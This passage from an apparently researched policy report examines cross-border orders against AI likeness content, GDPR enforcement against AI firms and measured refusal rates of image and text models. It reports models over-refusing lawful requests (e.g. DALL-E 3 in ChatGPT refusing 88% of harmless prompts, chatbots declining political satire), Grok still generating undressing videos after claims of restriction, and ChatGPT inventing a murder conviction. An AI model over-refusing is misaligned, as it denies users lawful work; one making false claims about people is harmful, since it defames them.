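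### Enforcement abroad

Another of Kennett's reasons for refusing was that experts on both sides agreed no American court would enforce the injunction. He thought courts should hesitate to make orders they cannot enforce.

Two American cases support that expectation. Yahoo sued the French groups in California in December 2000, and in November 2001 a federal judge declared that the First Amendment prevented American courts from enforcing the French order. Case documents collected by EFF show that an appeals court reversed this in August 2004 because the judge lacked jurisdiction over the French groups. In 2006 a larger panel of the same court dismissed Yahoo's suit, but its judges disagreed about the reason and did not decide the free-speech question. The French groups never collected the daily penalty.

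After *Equustek*, Google sued in California. Equustek did not defend the case, and in December 2017 a federal judge permanently barred enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States. He relied on Section 230, because the order treated Google as the publisher of other people's websites. Google then asked the British Columbia court to lift the injunction. The court refused in 2018 because the American judgment did not forbid Google to remove the results. Under the *Hartford Fire* test there was still no true conflict, since the United States had only declined to enforce what Canada required.

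These American rulings, like the SPEECH Act, protect only a company's American assets. Google also has staff and revenue in Canada, so it had good reason to obey the Canadian court despite winning in California.

### From a post to a capability

All these orders concerned things that already existed. The Australian notice listed 65 addresses, and anyone could check later whether they still worked. To stop a model from making the minister's clip, a court has to tell the provider how the model must respond to requests that nobody has sent yet. Such an order restricts what the model can do, and a judge cannot check compliance by going through a list.

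After the Grok scandal, a Dutch court issued the first European injunction of this kind against an image generator, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content* (2026). Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that combats online abuse, had sued xAI and two companies that run X. Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), dated 26 March, prohibits xAI from generating or distributing sexual images through a function that undresses people who live in the Netherlands, unless they have expressly consented. It also bars both X companies from offering Grok on the platform while xAI is in breach. Each of the three companies owes €100,000 for every day it fails to comply, up to €10 million.

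The companies had told Offlimits on 6 March that Grok could not make such images. They wrote that their restrictions on pictures of real people in revealing clothing had applied worldwide since at least 20 January. The worldwide restrictions would have replaced the geoblock X had announced on 14 January, though Reuters reporters were still getting sexualised pictures at the end of January. On 9 March Offlimits uploaded a photograph of a real man and got a video of him undressing, without being prompted to confirm that he had consented.

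xAI also argued that users make the images and that Grok is only their tool. The judge replied that the company controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is liable for them. A provider cannot count on the defence that protects a mere host.

The order protects people who live in the Netherlands, wherever the user is. The judge reasoned that a Dutch resident suffers the harm at home even if X distributes the picture abroad. For sexual images of invented children, who have no country of residence, he found that he had no power over what the American company X Corp. offers outside the Netherlands.

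Offlimits (2026) announced that the ruling applies worldwide, because Grok does not check where the people in its pictures live. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, describes a ban on images of people who live in the Netherlands. Golunova is right about the ban's legal scope, but its practical effect is probably worldwide, as Offlimits says. Only about one person in 450 lives in the Netherlands, but if Grok cannot tell which photographs show them, its operator can comply only by blocking the undressing function entirely or getting consent from everyone pictured. A database of Dutch residents' faces would let the function continue for everyone else, but the invasion of privacy would be grossly disproportionate.

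For undressing pictures, this side effect does little harm, since hardly any of the blocked images have a legitimate use. Some countries punish only the sharing of such pictures, so Offlimits' lawyer overstated the law by saying that undressing people without their explicit consent is forbidden everywhere in the world. Still, few governments would defend a right to make them. The same side effect would do far more harm to satire. If a court barred realistic mockery of Danish residents, and the provider could not tell who lived in Denmark and so blocked it for everyone, Americans could no longer use the model to mock their own senators realistically.

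Penalties also work differently when an order covers everything a model might produce. The Amsterdam judge noted that the companies had called guaranteeing 100% compliance technically impossible, but he set no acceptable failure rate. Suppose users make 30,000 attempts a day to obtain forbidden images and the filter stops all but one in 10,000. At least one image would get through on about 95% of days (1 − e⁻³ ≈ 0.95). If a court counted each of those days as a breach, the provider would reach the €10 million cap in about 105 days. An order that set a maximum failure rate and a testing method would be fairer to the provider and easier to check.

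In July 2026 the British MP Jess Asato sought similar controls, asking the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*). An order that protected only one named person would be simpler to follow, because the provider could check pictures against her face without knowing where anyone lives. In the United States, a Minnesota law that took effect on 1 August prohibited developers from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate body parts that the original photograph did not show. *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reported in early October that a federal appeals court had blocked the law. If a state's own law against the capability is in doubt, an American court seems unlikely to help enforce a Dutch order.

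### Equivalent content

Courts came closest to ordering control over future material in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019). A Facebook user had shared an article about Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, then leader of the Greens in the Austrian parliament, and called her a "lousy traitor" and a "corrupt oaf". An Austrian court ordered Facebook to stop showing her photograph with the same words or words of equivalent meaning. Facebook blocked the post in Austria and appealed. Austria's Supreme Court then asked the EU's Court of Justice how far such an order could go.

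The EU court ruled on 3 October 2019 that a judge may order a host to remove identical copies of an unlawful post, whoever uploads them. The order may also cover equivalent posts, but only if their message is essentially unchanged, the order specifies what to look for, such as the person's name, and the host can find them with automated tools without making its own legal assessment. The court held that EU law does not prevent such an order from applying worldwide, although member states must respect international law. It did not say when a worldwide order would be appropriate. Austria's Supreme Court upheld the injunction against Facebook in 2020.

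For identical copies, a host can compute a digital fingerprint of the unlawful file and compare every upload with it. This is little use for a generator, because two runs of the same request rarely produce identical files. The provider would have to apply the equivalence test to every request or finished clip. For the singing minister, that would take three checks:

1. Does the clip show the minister, whether the user typed her name, uploaded her photograph or described her?
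2. Does it contain the elements that the order specifies, such as a realistic performance of a song?
3. Do the words carry the same message as the song that the court found unlawful?

Software can make the first two checks with some errors, but the third is much harder. One user might ask for a rap that makes the same accusation in different words. Another might keep the tune and the setting but have the minister praise her government. The second clip looks and sounds more like the original, even though it drops the accusation. A third user might quote the offending verse in a video that explains why the court banned it.

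Deciding among these means interpreting the lyrics and sometimes judging whether they are lawful, an assessment the EU court said a host need not make. A Danish judge who followed the ruling could perhaps order the provider to refuse realistic clips of the minister singing particular lines. An order to refuse anything that unlawfully mocks her would require the filter to separate lawful mockery from unlawful. But a user could easily evade the narrower order by rewriting the verse.

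A filter can also refuse many more lawful requests than banned ones. Suppose a provider receives a million requests a day, of which 100 ask for something equivalent to the banned clip. A filter that catches 95 of them and wrongly refuses one in 1,000 of the others would refuse about 1,000 lawful requests a day. If the order applied worldwide, those refusals would affect users everywhere. The provider could reduce them by running the message check only after the face check has found the minister.

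### The Delhi rule and the singing minister

Singh's rule is clear when applied to a post. An Indian court might find the clip likely to deceive viewers in Chennai and therefore unlawful, though this is far from certain for satire of a foreign politician. The table shows how the rule would treat different copies if the court did.

| What happens to the clip | Result under the Delhi rule |
|---|---|
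| The American posts it from Ohio | The platform blocks it in India |
| A viewer in Chennai downloads it and posts it again | The platform removes that copy worldwide |
| The American posts it through a VPN server in Mumbai | The platform removes it worldwide, because the address is Indian |
| A critic in Chennai posts it through a VPN server in London | The platform blocks it in India |
| A user in Chennai generates it and keeps it | There is no post to remove |

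The first two copies are identical, so removing one would hardly affect Americans, who could still watch the Ohio copy. A similar removal would matter far more to an Indian satirist whose own clip exists nowhere else, since he would lose his foreign audience as well as his Indian one.

Singh's rule is harder to apply to the model itself, because it depends on where content is uploaded, and a model's capability isn't uploaded. The nearest equivalent to an upload from India is a request sent from India. The provider would have to refuse that request wherever its servers are and wherever the user plans to post the result, but it could still make the same clip for someone in Ohio. The rule reaches furthest when someone posts from India, but applied to generation it would only block requests from that country. The Amsterdam order becomes broader when applied to the model, because it depends on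 where the person depicted lives, and a provider that doesn't know this has to restrict everyone.

An Indian court might not start from Singh's rule, which rests on her reading of the Act's protection for intermediaries. The Act denies that protection to a service that selects or modifies the information it transmits, so the court could treat the provider as a maker of the clip and apply the law on personality rights without first asking where it was uploaded.

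## What data protection enforcement made global services do

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, long enough to show how companies respond over several years when one region regulates services used worldwide. Likeness orders against AI models are too recent to show this. In response to the GDPR, some companies changed their service worldwide, some changed it only in Europe, some left the European market, and a few ignored the law.

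### Faces, voices and false statements as personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. This includes a recognisable face or voice, and also statements about someone, even false ones, since the law requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people demand corrections. The singing-minister clip is therefore personal data, although it is entirely invented. The minister's face becomes biometric data, which has stricter protection, only when software measures it to identify her.

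The GDPR exempts what people do for purely personal purposes, which helps the user but not the company whose model makes the clip. Member states must also reconcile the law with freedom of expression, and exempt journalism and art where necessary. They have done this differently, so the GDPR leaves much of the question of satire to each country.

Under Article 3, the GDPR covers an organisation with an establishment in the EU, such as a subsidiary, if the processing is part of that establishment's activities, wherever the computers are. It also covers a company with no establishment there that offers goods or services to people in the EU, whatever their nationality, or monitors their behaviour.

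Suppose a user in Ohio makes a picture of the schoolteacher in Aarhus. If the provider has a Dublin subsidiary that sells the same service, the GDPR may well apply. If the provider has no European office and no European customers, one picture of a Dane probably doesn't bring the provider under the GDPR, unless a court counts making the picture as monitoring her.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

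On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It could also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante was also concerned about training without a legal basis, false statements about people and the lack of any age check. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy.

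On 11 April the Garante offered to lift the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, most of them by the end of the month. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its later decision to fine the company, lists the conditions. Several applied only to people connecting from Italy. One required OpenAI to give anyone in Italy, including people who had never used ChatGPT, a tool to have false information about themselves corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible.

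ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after about four weeks. In a statement reproduced in ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante wrote that OpenAI had given more information to Europeans and, in some cases, to people outside Europe. Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023) reports that OpenAI introduced a form for EU users to object to training and an age check for Italy. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* adds that returning Italian users saw a "welcome back" page with links to the new privacy policy.

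| Change in March and April 2023 | Who was affected |
|---|---|
| Suspension of ChatGPT | Italy |
| Age check and "welcome back" page | Italy |
| Form for objecting to the use of personal data in training | Europe |
| Fuller information on data use | Europe, and in part other countries |
| Switch that keeps new conversations out of training | All users |

The switch that lets users opt out of training went furthest. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Will Let Users Decide Whether AI Will Train on Their Data* (2023) dates it to 25 April, three days before the Italian service returned. OpenAI's announcement, *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT*, presents it as an easier way to opt out and does not mention Italy. The timing suggests that the Italian order at least hastened it.

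OpenAI had no ready way to meet the demand for correction, which was the condition closest to likeness. It told the Garante that it was still researching the problem and that people could meanwhile send requests by email or through a form. A company can add a form or a switch within weeks, but it is much harder to make a language model stop inventing things about a particular person.

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024 and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. In March 2025 a court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law.

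The court reasoned that the wrong authority had decided the case. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. A company without an EU establishment can face every national regulator separately. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, so the Garante should have passed the case to the Irish regulator then, as other authorities did.

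The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that OpenAI had completed before that date. The court replied that the test is whether an authority has already taken its final decision when the company gains its establishment. The law firm ADVANT Nctm explains in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the Garante's approach would have required deciding what kind of infringement had occurred before anyone knew which regulator was competent. The firm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations.

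Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts the annulled decision as the only final GDPR enforcement action on generative AI, but this overlooks the €5 million fine that the Garante imposed in 2025 on Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika. The Italian order led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within a month, a year and a half before any fine. A provider that is losing users every day has a much stronger reason to negotiate than one that can contest a fine for years.

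### Delay, separate versions and departure

Meta waited instead. In June 2024 it planned to train its AI on the public posts of adult European users of Facebook and Instagram. Ireland's regulator asked it to hold off, and Meta postponed both the training and the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI, which was already available in the United States. Meta brought a text-only version to 41 European countries in March 2025 and began the training that May, after offering Europeans a form to object to it.

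Meta also withheld some downloadable models. The licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights in the models that could interpret pictures. Europeans could still use finished products that other companies had built with those models. A licence cannot stop somebody in Copenhagen from downloading a copy, but it can deter a European company that fears a lawsuit. Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment in general, so the GDPR was at most part of the reason.

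When the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* blocked readers in most of Europe. About two months later, more than 1,000 American news sites were still unavailable to Europeans, according to a list kept by Joseph O'Connor. Most local American papers earn little from readers in Europe, so they had little to lose by blocking them.

Other publishers gave Europeans a different version of their service. *USA Today* removed advertising trackers from its European version, and a web developer, Marcel Freinbichler, found that the front page shrank to about half a megabyte from the 5.2 megabytes American readers still received. The *Washington Post* offered Europeans a subscription without advertising or tracking for $90 a year, $30 more than its basic one. Both papers could evidently serve a more private page but chose not to make it the worldwide default,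 because tracking earned them money elsewhere.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, copies photos of faces from websites and social media and sells a search engine for them, mainly to police forces. A customer uploads a picture of someone and gets other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages where they appeared. According to the Austrian privacy group noyb, Clearview claims to hold more than 60 billion photos.

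Authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined Clearview roughly €100 million in total, and Austria's authority found its conduct illegal. The Dutch authority imposed the largest fine, €30.5 million, in September 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Clearview faced up to €5.1 million more if it did not stop, and that France had already added a penalty to its €20 million fine.

Clearview had paid nothing by April 2025, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon and Italy's IrpiMedia. No later report of a payment had appeared by early December 2026. The company appears to have no office or assets in the EU, and no treaty obliges American courts to collect a European regulator's fine. When Greece's consulate in New York tried to serve the Greek decision, no company representative came to receive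 it.

Regulators and campaigners have therefore tried to hold others responsible. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face penalties for using Clearview, and it investigated whether the company's directors were personally liable. noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, which could expose the managers to arrest if they travel to Europe.

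Clearview says it has no customers in the EU, and its service appears to be reachable from there only through a VPN. The company has thus stopped selling in Europe but kept European faces in its database. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, argued that it was "impossible to delete data from French residents" because nobody can tell from a public photo whether the person is French. Clearview responded to this difficulty by treating no one as protected. xAI faces the same difficulty under the Amsterdam order.

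Britain is the only European country where Clearview has fought its fine in court. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement and government bodies. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). It accepted three of the ICO's four grounds, found that Clearview's processing was related to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, and held that serving foreign governments did not take the company outside British law.

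The Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal in that case in December 2025, and a Court of Appeal hearing was announced for the week of 19 October 2026 (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*). No report of a judgment had appeared by early December 2026. Clearview denies that it monitors behaviour and says that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Privacy International, a campaign group that joined the case, replies that serving foreign police does not exempt the company (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

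If Clearview loses, it won't owe the fine immediately. The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the first tribunal, which must decide whether the fine and the deletion order were justified. The regulator would then need a way to collect the fine from a company in New York.

Large companies with European offices have also paid little so far, but for a different reason. An Irish court must confirm each fine before the company owes it. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) puts the Irish regulator's fines at about €4.5 billion overall and the amount paid at barely €20 million. Companies such as Google and Meta have assets in Ireland from which the state can eventually collect, so they bargain with the regulator while they appeal.

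### Measured effects on websites, apps and AI providers

*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), by Christian Peukert, Stefan Bechtold and colleagues, examined how common each response is among websites, which individual cases can't show. It followed more than 110,000 sites from 12 months before the GDPR took effect until six months after, and recorded their requests to other companies' servers. Opening a page usually triggers such requests, which load advertising, visitor statistics tools or fonts.

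Sites cut their contacts with outside suppliers after May 2018, especially contacts that involved personal data. Sites aimed at audiences outside the EU did too, though the law did not bind them. This is good evidence that a European rule can change services elsewhere without an order, but it doesn't show why. Some owners may have worried about occasional European visitors, and some suppliers may have changed their product for all customers. Google lost less than its smaller rivals and gained market share.

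The effect may also have been brief. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked over 27,000 leading websites. The sites' use of outside suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15% in the week after the GDPR took effect, but the overall drop had faded by the end of 2018. It lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. Continued enforcement seems to have mattered more than the law's taking effect.

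Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They attributed the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, and found that the number of new apps entering the store fell by about half. Using an economic model, they estimated that users lost about a third of the benefit they would otherwise have had from apps.

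These estimates compare the store before and after the law, with no comparison group of apps that the law didn't affect. Google was also removing apps that broke its own rules in those years, which may explain some of the exits. Even so, the estimates suggest that such laws could drive out small providers. A company the size of Meta can employ lawyers for nine months until a regulator is satisfied, while a developer with one face-swapping app may close it instead.

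The closest measurement of AI companies is a study of their privacy policies. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected 74 past and present privacy policies and 115 supporting documents from 11 providers in five countries, up to August 2025. They compared each version with the previous one and sorted the 3,463 changed sentences by subject. They then compared the changes with a timeline of product launches and regulatory actions.

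Providers treated regions differently in three ways. OpenAI had a separate privacy policy for Europe, Anthropic put a section for residents of Brazil inside its general policy, and Meta published separate terms for the UK. They cited the GDPR and California's privacy act most often. Even DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used the GDPR's term "data controller". Only the French company Mistral explicitly mentioned the EU's AI Act.

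After a regulator acted, usually only one company changed its documents. OpenAI added explanations of its legal basis and of model training a month after the Italian order. After Ireland's regulator went to court in August 2024 over X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, xAI took almost three months to add a section for Europe. It later moved that section into an addendum, which it could revise without changing the worldwide policy. Tao and colleagues treat the timing of these changes as correlation.

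The study also found that providers were naming fewer laws. OpenAI retitled its section on California as one on US states in general, and replaced the name of the California act with "local law". Vague wording lets one document serve many countries, but the schoolteacher can't learn from it which rights she has. The study measured promises, and a worldwide promise may change little in practice. It cites a survey of 211 chatbot users in which only 7% had opted out of training.

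One regional clause, in Meta's AI terms, deals directly with faces. It bars users from uploading images of Illinois or Texas residents unless the user has legal authority to consent for them. Both states restrict the collection of face measurements. Like the Amsterdam order, the clause depends on where the person pictured lives, but it leaves the user to find that out. It may move some of the legal risk to the user, but it does not protect an Illinois resident whose picture a stranger uploads without reading the terms.

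### A false murder story and a false advert

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, asked ChatGPT in 2024 who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, so a neighbour could have believed it.

With noyb's support, Holmen complained to Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025. Citing the duty of accuracy, Holmen argued that a small notice about possible mistakes does not excuse a false claim of a murder conviction. Holmen asked the authority to fine OpenAI and make it delete the defamatory output and adjust the model to stop producing such results. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb objected that the false data might remain inside the model.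 The authority appears not to have decided the complaint yet.

The remedy is difficult because a provider can't find and correct a single sentence in a model's weights. In an earlier case, about a public figure's wrong date of birth, OpenAI told the complainant that it could block the date only by blocking all other information about the person too. The same filter, applied to likeness, would block lawful satire of the minister along with a deceptive clip.

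The EU's Court of Justice went further in *X v Russmedia Digital*, which it decided on 2 December 2025. In 2018 an unknown person had placed an advert with a woman's photographs and telephone number on Publi24, a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia. The advert falsely presented her as offering sexual services. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

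The court held that Russmedia and the advertiser were jointly responsible for the personal data. Russmedia's terms allowed it to use, copy and pass on adverts for its own commercial purposes, so it did more than store them. It could not escape its GDPR duties by invoking the EU rule that generally protects hosts from liability for unlawful material they do not know about.

Those duties begin before publication. The operator of a marketplace must:

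- identify adverts that contain sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life;
- check whether the advertiser is the person concerned;
- refuse the advert if not, unless the advertiser can show that person's explicit consent or another legal ground;
- take security measures against the copying of such adverts to other sites.

For sexual images, this amounts to an opt-in consent rule. The data counted as sensitive even though the advert was false. The case returned to the Court of Appeal in Cluj, which must apply the ruling to the woman's claim for compensation.

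The ruling concerned a marketplace, and lawyers disagree about whether it extends to social networks. A provider that runs a public feed of users' clips has at least as much control over them as Russmedia had over its adverts, and it also made the clips. Such a provider would be unwise to wait for complaints before acting on sexual clips of real people. A provider that only gives the file to its user is less like Russmedia, since it publishes nothing.

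Political satire is harder to deal with because the GDPR also treats data that reveal political opinions as sensitive, and a realistic clip of the minister singing against her own government attributes an opinion to her. If a court applied *Russmedia* literally, a provider would need her explicit consent to publish ordinary mockery. The exemptions for art and journalism should prevent that in most member states, but each country has written its own.

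### How likeness differs from cookies

The changes that spread beyond Europe cost companies little and took nothing from people elsewhere. For example, ChatGPT added a setting that lets users keep their chats out of training, and some websites removed trackers. Where a worldwide change threatened income, as with newspaper advertising or Meta's training data, companies ran a separate version for Europe or withheld the service there. The EU's power to exclude companies swayed OpenAI and Meta, which wanted European users, but it could not sway Clearview.

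Undressing images resemble trackers in this respect, and xAI's statement that it had restricted them worldwide fits the pattern. Realistic satire differs because a refused clip leaves the American satirist with nothing, whereas visitors to a website can still read the article after the trackers are removed. The record therefore suggests that providers will tend to apply European rules to sexual images worldwide but to political satire only in Europe, unless distinguishing between users or faces costs them more than the lost satire is worth to them.

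Consent forms also protect the person using the service, so a website can protect a visitor from Copenhagen by checking where the request comes from. Likeness law protects people who may never have opened the app, which makes Clearview a better comparison than cookie notices. Clearview kept European customers out, but this did not protect the Europeans in its database.

An order modelled on the ChatGPT case can have the same weakness. In October 2025 the Garante ordered the British Virgin Islands operator of Clothoff, an app for undressing people in photographs, to stop processing Italian users' data. The order does not cover users abroad, who could still use the app on photographs of Italian women.

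## How much lawful expression stricter rules remove

Under any of the four policies, a provider will block some lawful clips and let through some harmful ones. Supporters of the home-country standard worry most about losing lawful clips, while supporters of a strict worldwide rule worry most about the harmful clips that get through. Over-removal is the blocking or deletion of lawful material to avoid liability. Researchers have studied it for about twenty years on services that host other people's material, but have only recently begun to measure it in generative models.

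### Copyright notices

American copyright law provides the longest record of how removal rules affect lawful expression. Since 1998, hosts have had to remove material promptly after a valid notice to keep their protection from liability for users' infringements. The NO FAKES bill would create a similar procedure for replicas.

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, studied how the copyright takedown procedure worked, partly by checking notices by hand. Copyright Evidence's *Karaganis and Urban (2015)*, a catalogue entry on an earlier article from the project, describes a representative sample of 1,800 of the 108 million requests that Google Search received in six months of 2013. More than 28% of the requests were questionable, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*. Nearly 5% did not target the allegedly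 infringing material, and another 24% raised other doubts, for example about fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without a licence.

On these figures, Google received about 30 million questionable requests in six months. But a questionable request can still be justified, and the figure counts rightsholders' requests, not the lawful pages removed. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the notices came from one public database, Lumen, and that most had been sent to Google. That is a good reason not to apply the 28% to small hosts.

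According to Copyright Evidence's *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)*, mistakes in automated notices mostly involved misidentifying the work, while those in notices from smaller rightsholders mostly involved a weak underlying claim. A minister's press office would probably make the second kind of mistake, since it would recognise her face but might overstate her rights against a satirist.

CREATe, a British copyright research centre, lists later studies of notice accuracy, the newest from 2021. All of this evidence is only historical background for likeness, because the notices were about copied works and predate today's image and video generators.

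### Deleted comments in three countries

*Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), a study by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, examined deleted comments from 60 large media and political pages in France, Germany and Sweden. In June and July 2023, researchers copied the pages' comments every eight to ten minutes and noted which ones later disappeared. Of 1,276,731 comments, 43,497 were deleted. Lawyers from each country then assessed random samples of the deleted comments.

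| Country and platform | Comments deleted | Lawful share of deleted comments | Lawful comments deleted per 1,000 posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, YouTube | 11.46% | 98.9% | 113 |
| France, YouTube | 7.23% | 87.5% | 63 |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.07% | 94.6% | 39 |
| France, Facebook | 1.19% | 92.1% | 11 |
| Germany, Facebook | 0.58% | 99.7% | 6 |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.46% | 94.6% | 4 |

The last column, which multiplies the other two, is a better measure of what readers lost than the lawful share, which the think tank emphasised. The lawful share is high everywhere, but if nearly all comments are lawful, a service that deleted comments at random would also have a share close to 100%.

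Neither column shows how much the law contributed to deletions, because the researchers could not tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment, and platforms also ban much lawful content. The lawful comments that were deleted include spam, although on average more than 56% of all deleted comments were ordinary opinions. The think tank suggested that platforms in Germany may have deleted too much for fear of fines under the country's Network Enforcement Act. Yet under that same law, the share of comments deleted was about 20 times as high on YouTube's German pages as on Facebook's, and Facebook's German pages lost a smaller share than its French ones. The habits of platforms and page owners therefore seem to affect deletion rates more than the statute does.

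The study has two further limits as evidence about likeness. The lawyers mainly applied criminal law, so a comment that violated only a civil right counted as lawful. The study also left out intimate images shared without consent.

### Search results that Google kept

Companies that are legally required to consider removal requests do not always grant them. Google has had to apply the EU's right to delisting since 2014. According to its *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, the company had ruled on about 5.9 million web addresses by February 2025, removing 51.3% and keeping the rest. In one case, a Bulgarian politician asked Google to remove 11 articles and blog posts about allegedly illegal professional conduct, and Google kept them all because of the politician's public role. Polskie Radio reported that Google approved roughly half of the requests in Poland, where the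 number rose from about 13,800 in 2024 to 24,200 in 2025.

Some of the refusals were for technical reasons or concerned duplicates, so Google rejected less than 48.7% on public-interest grounds. The figures don't measure how often its decisions were right, but they do show that a company can refuse requests when the law requires it to weigh the public interest and a refusal doesn't automatically cost it money. The NO FAKES bill, by contrast, would make a service pay damages for wrongly ignoring a notice.

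Google's staff also have time to read each request. They have received about 1,700 addresses a day on average, whereas OpenAI's users make more than 400 million images a day. A provider at that scale has to leave nearly all its decisions to software.

### Image models

Tests of image models are newer, and few involve real people. In March 2026, Hoag, Modas and colleagues at Sony AI gave 14 models 1,809 requests each, covering celebrities, fictional characters and logos (*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, 2026). The simplest were for "a depiction of" an actor such as Daniel Craig, with no joke, insult or product.

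Two Amazon models and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused nearly every request that named a celebrity. The three models with downloadable weights refused none, and Stability AI's hosted models refused about 1% of all requests. An American may lawfully make a portrait of a celebrity for private use, so whether a lawful request succeeds depends on which company receives it. Google's Nano Banana also refused 39% of the 30-word descriptions that left out the celebrity's name, even though some were general enough to fit many people.

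Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, measured both kinds of mistake. They wrote harmless requests that sounded risky and paired them with harmful versions. These are the refusal rates for requests about individuals' private information:

| System | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 88% | 93% |
| Imagen 3 | 36% | 58.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 14.5% | 10% |
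| DALL-E 3 for developers | 7.5% | 55% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0% | 0% |

DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT stopped 38 more of every 100 harmful requests than the developers' version did, but it also refused about 80 more of every 100 harmless ones. Across the nine subjects that Cheng and colleagues tested, systems that were safer on harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones (a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 is perfect). These rates overstate everyday refusals because the researchers kept only requests that another model tended to refuse. Newer models may also balance the two better.

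Refusals can vary by country too. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) asked for the same generic scenes in 31 combinations of country and language in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*. In January 2025, DALL-E 3 refused 72% of political requests about China and 66% of those about Taiwan, but under 17% of those about English-speaking countries. The high rate for Taiwan, a democracy, suggests that the system was not simply following national censorship laws. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 showed no major skew and Google's Imagen 4 refused nothing. The requests named no real politicians. The language usually changed with the country, so the test could not separate the effects of country and language.

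### Text models on named politicians

The best evidence on biography and political criticism comes from text generation. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied et al., 2025) examined how 14 models responded when asked to "tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. The models refused 3.3% of the time. Two Russian models refused unusually often in Russian. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, refused more often about people born in China, and DeepSeek would not describe Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Some refusals were harmless, such as when a model did not know the person.

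For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026), researchers asked models to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that punish such criticism and 14% of those about free countries. The researchers sent the requests from Australia to models hosted mostly in the United States, according to the Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want*. PBS (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles III but declined to write them against Thailand's king or China's leader.

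This resembles what a strictest common rule would do if it included Thailand's law on insulting the king, but the companies may never have adopted such a rule. The board could not determine the cause but suggested biases in the training data or the companies' own caution about liability, according to the Inquirer's *AI chatbots might spread gov’t curbs on online speech*. Either could make a model refuse lawful satire even under a policy that permits it.

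### The missing experiment

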